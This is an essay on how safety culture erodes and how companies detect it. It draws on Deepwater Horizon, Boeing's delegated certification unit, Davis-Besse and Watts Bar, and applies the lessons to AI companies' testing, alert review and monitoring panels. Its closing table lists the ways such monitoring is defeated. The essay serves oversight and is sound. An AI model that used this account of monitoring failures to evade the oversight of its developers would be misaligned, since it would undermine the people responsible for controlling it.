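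The New York Times reported in *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010) that only about half of the workers on the Deepwater Horizon felt they could report a risky action without reprisal. Some also thought that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One said that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock, adding, "We can only work around so much," as quoted by SEJ, a society of environmental journalists. Lloyd's Register surveyed the Deepwater Horizon and three other Transocean rigs. Across all four, 43% of workers feared reprisals, compared with about 54% on the Deepwater Horizon, according to Energy Voice. If these figures come only from interviews with about 40 people per rig, the difference could be chance, but even 43% is a bad result.

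The workers traced their fear to decisions made at headquarters in Houston, not to the leaders on the rig. Those leaders could listen to a complaint about maintenance but probably couldn't send the rig to dry dock. In its summary of the survey, Transocean called the rig's safety management "relatively strong" and said workers thought well of the managers aboard. A spokesman accused the Times of quoting the criticisms out of context. Both accounts may be accurate, since a crew can trust its local managers and fear head office. But an executive who read only the summary would have had little reason to act.

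Transocean also had very little time. It is unclear whether anybody in Houston had read the results by 20 April, and catching up on maintenance would have taken longer than five weeks. Two months before the explosion, Britain's safety regulator had warned Transocean that the most prominent sign of its culture in the North Sea was "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010). But the regulator had no power over a rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

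A better response to the survey might not have prevented the blowout, which investigators traced mainly to a failed cement seal and a misread pressure test. But a US government panel also found that people had bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Transocean strongly disagreed with the panel's findings. A frightened crew is unlikely to report departures from safety practice such as bypassed alarms.

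Before an AI company runs a survey, it can decide who must respond to a bad result, by what date, and what happens if they don't. It isn't enough for the result to reach someone with the authority to act. The two OpenAI employees who warned about inadequate safeguards reached executives who could have delayed the tests, but the executives kept to the schedule. It helps to make stopping the default, because someone then has to argue for continuing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works this way.

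The company can also test whether people use their authority to stop work. If nobody has delayed a launch in two years, either every launch was ready or people were afraid to delay one. A drill could help show which. With the board's agreement, someone could add an invented but serious test result to a release review, watch whether the release stops, and tell the participants afterwards.

### The monitor's boss shouldn't have the deadline

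Some of the people who could have objected to the 737 MAX's design worked for Boeing. US law has long allowed the FAA, the aviation regulator, to delegate parts of its work to the industry. At Boeing, a unit of more than 1,000 people inspects parts, witnesses tests and approves designs on the FAA's behalf, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Its members must do this work independently of Boeing, which pays their salaries.

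Delegation makes sense because the company that designs an aircraft employs many of the people who understand it. But Boeing had a strong commercial interest in what those employees found. It wanted the FAA to certify the MAX as a variant of the existing 737 so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training, as Barkett and colleagues explain. Boeing had a warning almost two years before the first crash. In an internal survey from November 2016, during the MAX's certification, 39% of the Boeing employees who did delegated work said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", according to a 2020 report by a US House committee.

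After the crashes, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture and its delegated work. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. By the time it reported in February 2024, Boeing had separated the unit from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to advise members. The panel thought the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference, but found several ways in which the unit still depended on the company:

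- Managers could retaliate through salaries and through the rankings used for furloughs.
- Some engineers had a new supervisor on paper and went on reporting to the old one.
- The yearly audit of an engineer's delegated work involved the company supervisor who controlled that engineer's pay.
- A manager could end up investigating a safety report from within their own reporting chain.

Boeing's staff also doubted that its reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. The panel couldn't confirm that anybody systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. The panel asked for figures on whether the reforms to the delegated unit were working, but Boeing supplied none.

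The panel also described a clear case of erosion at Boeing. The company's specialists in how pilots use a cockpit had once worked closely together in the Seattle area and set the standard for the industry. Reorganisation, downsizing, decentralisation and the relocation of headquarters then gradually weakened their influence. None of these changes was a decision about cockpit safety, so a register of safety exceptions would probably not have recorded any of them.

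The panel relied mostly on interviews, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, so the report can't show how often managers retaliated. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), including some about the FAA itself. Monitors outside a company can also have managers who want the project finished. FAA employees had described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own specialists without consulting them.

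A simple check for an AI company is to write down who sets the pay, staffing and deadlines of the people who test its models. If that person is an executive who also has research targets, as at OpenAI since its reorganisation, the testers are in much the same position as Boeing's unit. Many will resist the pressure, but the company could make this easier by requiring the board's consent to dismiss the head of testing and by having outsiders repeat a random sample of the tests.

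### Monitors get used to what they see

The resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant worked for the NRC, so the plant had no control over their pay. They still missed corrosion that had nearly eaten through the reactor's lid.

The cooling water in the Davis-Besse reactor contains boric acid, which leaves a crust where water leaks out and dries. Flanges above the reactor's lid had leaked for years, so staff had a fairly harmless explanation for the crust below them. But the crust could also have come from a crack in one of the nozzles that pass through the lid, which would be dangerous. In 1993, the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that people would detect a leak from such a crack before it did serious damage, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. While people believed this, they saw the crust as a cleaning problem.

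Other signs looked like cleaning problems too. Staff repeatedly cleaned boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters in radiation monitors, so staff had to change the filters far more often than before. According to the NRC, the plant later admitted that it had treated symptoms instead of causes. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector was even shown a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid.

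In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for the plant's next planned shutdown, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date in February. In early March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found the cavity by chance. It covered 20 to 30 square inches, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

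In 2000 the crust in the photograph had two plausible sources, so it looked less alarming than it does in hindsight. But the plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure-bearing metal, which gave the inspectors a clear baseline. Checking whether the plant met it would have required cleaning the whole lid and looking underneath. The plant's staff and the NRC accepted the convenient explanation without this check.

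The NRC afterwards changed its inspections to look for signs of a weak safety culture. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) presents an internal review of 15 years of data on how well this worked. Inspectors were highly effective at finding cultural causes at plants that were already in serious trouble. They also spotted possible weaknesses at better-performing plants, but sometimes struggled to get the owners to act before performance declined.

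The review also found that the NRC may have accidentally loosened one of its own checks. In 2015, it raised the number of minor safety findings that trigger closer supervision from two to three. Safety culture checks came with that closer supervision. The agency considered how the change would affect the risk of accidents, but the reviewers found no sign that it had considered the effect on these checks. Some NRC staff defended the new threshold as right for all kinds of oversight. Even if they are correct, the agency doesn't seem to have deliberately chosen that threshold for safety culture checks, and it didn't review the effect until 2022.

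Staff who have accepted a problem often still record how much work it causes. If engineers at an AI company restart a crashed monitor once a month, then once a week and then daily, the frequency of restarts is a measure of the problem, even if everybody involved calls them maintenance. A company can search its logs for routine fixes that are becoming more frequent and ask somebody from outside the team to explain each one. It could also show an outsider an ordinary day's alerts and ask which ones they would investigate, before the team comments on any of them. The team's explanations may be correct, but an outsider who hears them first is likely to adopt them.

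### When managers reward a number

The Deepwater Horizon's crew had a system for tracking safety problems. According to the Times article, nearly all the workers interviewed thought it was counterproductive, and many had entered fake data to get around it. Lloyd's Register concluded that the fake data had distorted the company's view of safety on the rig. One worker was terrified of getting fired for dropping something from a height, even though the area below was fenced off to keep people from being hurt.

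Transocean could nevertheless cite seven years on the rig without an injury that kept anyone off work. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* contrasts this record with the fear among the crew. The record may have been accurate, but it mostly measures falls and crushed fingers, not the risk of a blowout.

Transocean's executive bonuses show how poorly an injury rate can measure safety. In 2011, the company told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, judged by its injury statistics, and it paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. Nine of the 11 people killed on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 had worked for Transocean, but their deaths hardly changed an injury rate calculated across thousands of workers. After a public outcry, senior executives gave the safety part of their bonuses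 to a fund for the victims' families.

A measurement is informative as long as the easiest way to improve it is to do the work well. When pay or a job depends on the number, people, even honest ones, look for easier ways to improve it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an AI company offers its reviewers a bonus for closing 95% of alerts within a day, and the share rises from 80% to 97%. The company also plants ten fake serious alerts each month, and the reviewers now catch five of them instead of eight, possibly just because they are reading faster.

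Without the planted alerts, the company would have seen only the improvement. Any measure that managers reward therefore needs to be paired with a second one that would get worse if people took shortcuts, and that nobody is paid to improve. If the bonus depended on the planted alerts, reviewers would learn to recognize them, and the alerts would stop being useful.

Boeing's incentives were weak in a different way, because product safety made up only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022, as the expert panel calculated. The panel also noted that Boeing's safety training figures counted course completions but didn't measure what people had learned. A larger bonus for completing courses would increase completions but not necessarily learning, so it makes sense to measure learning before raising the bonus.

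OpenAI's proposal to hold managers accountable for incidents in their performance reviews carries a similar risk, because managers who have good reason to prevent incidents also have a reason to avoid hearing about them. Judging managers on how quickly they report an incident and what they change afterwards would be safer, since hiding one would then count against them.

### Combining weak signals

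A company can detect erosion better with several imperfect methods than with any one of them. Suppose a norm is eroding in 100 of 1,000 teams, and a survey flags 60% of those teams but also 20% of the other 900. The survey then flags 60 teams correctly and 180 wrongly, so only 25% of the flagged teams have an eroding norm.

The company also checks its exception records, which flag 70% of the eroding teams and 10% of the healthy ones. If the two methods make their errors independently, the teams divide like this:

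| Result | Eroding teams | Healthy teams | Chance that a team with this result is eroding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the team | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Only the exception records do | 28 | 72 | 28% |
| Only the survey does | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| Neither does | 12 | 648 | 2% |

The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a team has an eroding norm are 1 to 9. A flag from the survey triples them, because it is three times as common in eroding teams (60% against 20%). A flag from the records multiplies them by seven:

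1/9 × 3 × 7 = 21/9

Odds of 21 to 9 are a 70% chance. A clean exception record divides the odds by three, which cancels a survey flag and returns the team to the original 10%.

Investigating only the 60 teams with two flags would waste little time but miss 58 of the 100 eroding teams. Investigating every team with at least one flag would find 88 of them but would also mean visiting 252 healthy teams. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed team could do. One flag should be enough to justify investigating a team that keeps dangerous models isolated.

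These figures assume that the survey and the records err independently, but real errors often have a common cause. A team in the middle of a launch is tired and gives gloomy survey answers. It also logs more exceptions, though these may all be temporary and sensible. Suppose that for this reason, the survey flags 60 of the 90 healthy teams that the records flag, instead of 18. The chance that a team with both flags is eroding then falls from 70% to 41%.

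Misses are more dangerous when the survey and the records miss the same teams. A team that has come to believe six tests are the full list will say in the survey that it finishes every test, and it will log no exceptions. If the survey misses all 30 eroding teams that the records miss, a team with no flags has a 4.4% chance of having an eroding norm, more than twice the figure in the table. A third method that depends on the same belief, such as a self-assessment, would hardly help.

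A company can make its sources more independent by choosing some that don't depend on what the team considers normal, such as server logs or an outsider with the original list of ten tests. It also helps if the people judging one source don't know what another has shown. To find out how often all the methods miss a problem, the company has to inspect a few randomly chosen teams that no method flagged.

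### The nuclear industry's monitoring panels

US nuclear plants have a procedure for reviewing such signals together. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, issued it in 2010 as NEI 09-07 and revised it in *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014). The guidance is flexible, but the standard version has two groups.

At a nuclear plant, a monitoring panel of middle managers meets three or four times a year. Most members are responsible for one source of evidence, such as the plant's problem log, audits or inspection reports. They sort the evidence under a standard list of traits of a healthy safety culture, such as a questioning attitude, and look for patterns. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises plants to pay special attention to log entries that sound angry or complain that managers never fix a recurring problem, a tone that a counting rule would miss.

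The panel reports to the plant's senior managers, who meet at least twice a year to judge the culture. They assign each action an owner and a due date, and their chair should record dissenting opinions. Some confidential information, such as harassment claims, may go straight to the senior managers instead of the panel. An outside review board and the NRC check the process. Every two years, the plant also assesses the culture in more depth through surveys, interviews and observation, and uses this assessment as the baseline.

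That baseline matters because panels have found it useful to show trends over the past 18 months, and a moving window leaves out any earlier decline.

The early panels had trouble with their data. According to the NRC's notes in *Public Meeting on NEI 09-07 Pilot*, one plant in the 2010 pilots struggled to decide what counted as a problem worth coding, and a group of senior managers found the figures hard to interpret. Other plants collected so much data that they lost the useful signals in it. The 2014 version therefore puts less weight on statistics and more on frank discussion. This is sensible, but the result then depends heavily on who takes part. Most participants work at the plant and may share its idea of what is normal, though some plants also invite someone from elsewhere in the industry.

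There is little evidence that the panels detect problems early. The 2014 revision draws on plants' experience, shared at workshops, but NEI does not compare plants with and without panels. Contractors for the US Department of Energy have also adopted the method, as EFCOG's *Safety Culture Monitoring Process/Panel* describes, but this shows only that other managers favor it.

In the best-documented case, monitoring failed at Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee owned by a federal utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The plant had a monitoring panel when many of its control room staff became afraid to raise safety concerns. According to the TVA inspector general's report, *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017), the problem came to light after somebody complained to the inspector general's hotline in January 2016. In March, the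 Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent TVA a formal letter about a "chilled work environment". The inspector general blamed managers for putting schedule ahead of safety.

Consultants working for the inspector general listed the panel among five programmes that should have detected the early signs. They also concluded that managers had inappropriately influenced investigations into the plant's safety culture, according to TVA OIG. This kind of shared error is especially serious because one group of managers could affect several sources at once. In a later survey, three in four staff of the employee concerns programme, one of the five, had reservations about raising safety concerns themselves, according to the Times Free Press article *TVA inspector general says safety culture problems remain at Watts Bar*.

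The regulator found that Watts Bar had poor criteria for judging whether its culture met the standard, and that this had probably contributed to "missed opportunities" to act earlier (NRC, 2017). Without criteria set in advance, managers can look at the same evidence every quarter and conclude each time that it isn't quite bad enough to act on. TVA's managers accepted that they had helped to cause the problem, but called the consultants' information dated and questioned their methods.

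One plant is not enough evidence to conclude that the panels are useless, and outsiders hear mostly about the failures because a problem caught early causes no scandal. But Watts Bar fits a wider pattern described by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry. It says plant owners repeatedly had evidence of a poor safety culture and explained it away until the NRC stepped in.

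An AI company could set up a panel like this in a few weeks, because it needs only people who already handle the exceptions, logs, survey results and staff reports. Given what happened at Watts Bar, the company would be wise to write down beforehand which combination of results requires action. At least one member should come from outside the company and be able to take a disagreement to the board.

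### What each method needs

The table lists the main condition for each method and what AI companies have disclosed about meeting it. A company may do more than it has disclosed, so "none known" doesn't mean that no company meets the condition.

| Method | What it needs | How fast it can respond | How it is defeated | AI companies publicly known to meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception register | People who recognise a departure, and an outsider who can refuse a renewal | Days | Staff no longer see the departure as one | None known in full; OpenAI links research jobs by AI agents to approved safety cases |
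| Records of work | A fixed baseline and a second, independent count | Hours for a missing count; months for slow drift | Managers reset the baseline or reward the number | None known in full; OpenAI and Anthropic publish some monitoring figures |
| Staff survey and interviews | Anonymity, and questions about recent events | About three months | Everyone shares the eroded norm | None known |
| Staff reports | Protection, and a visible response to each report | The same day | Fear, or a belief that nothing will change | None known in full; OpenAI has published its policy but no results |
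| Embedded evaluators | Free choice of what to examine, and the right to publish | Weeks to months | Narrow scope; evaluators get used to the site | Anthropic for the most part, through METR; OpenAI in part |
| Tracking published rules | Every old version, and a list of changes | The day a new version appears | Practice changes while the text stays the same | Anthropic for the most part, though its lists leave out some changes |
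| Monitoring panel | Sources with independent errors, and criteria set beforehand | About three months; faster for urgent cases | Managers influence the sources, or members share the norm | None known |
| Automatic pause after an alert | A default that holds unless somebody shows the alert is false | 30 minutes at OpenAI | Staff dismiss real alerts as false | OpenAI, for likely breaches of critical security boundaries |
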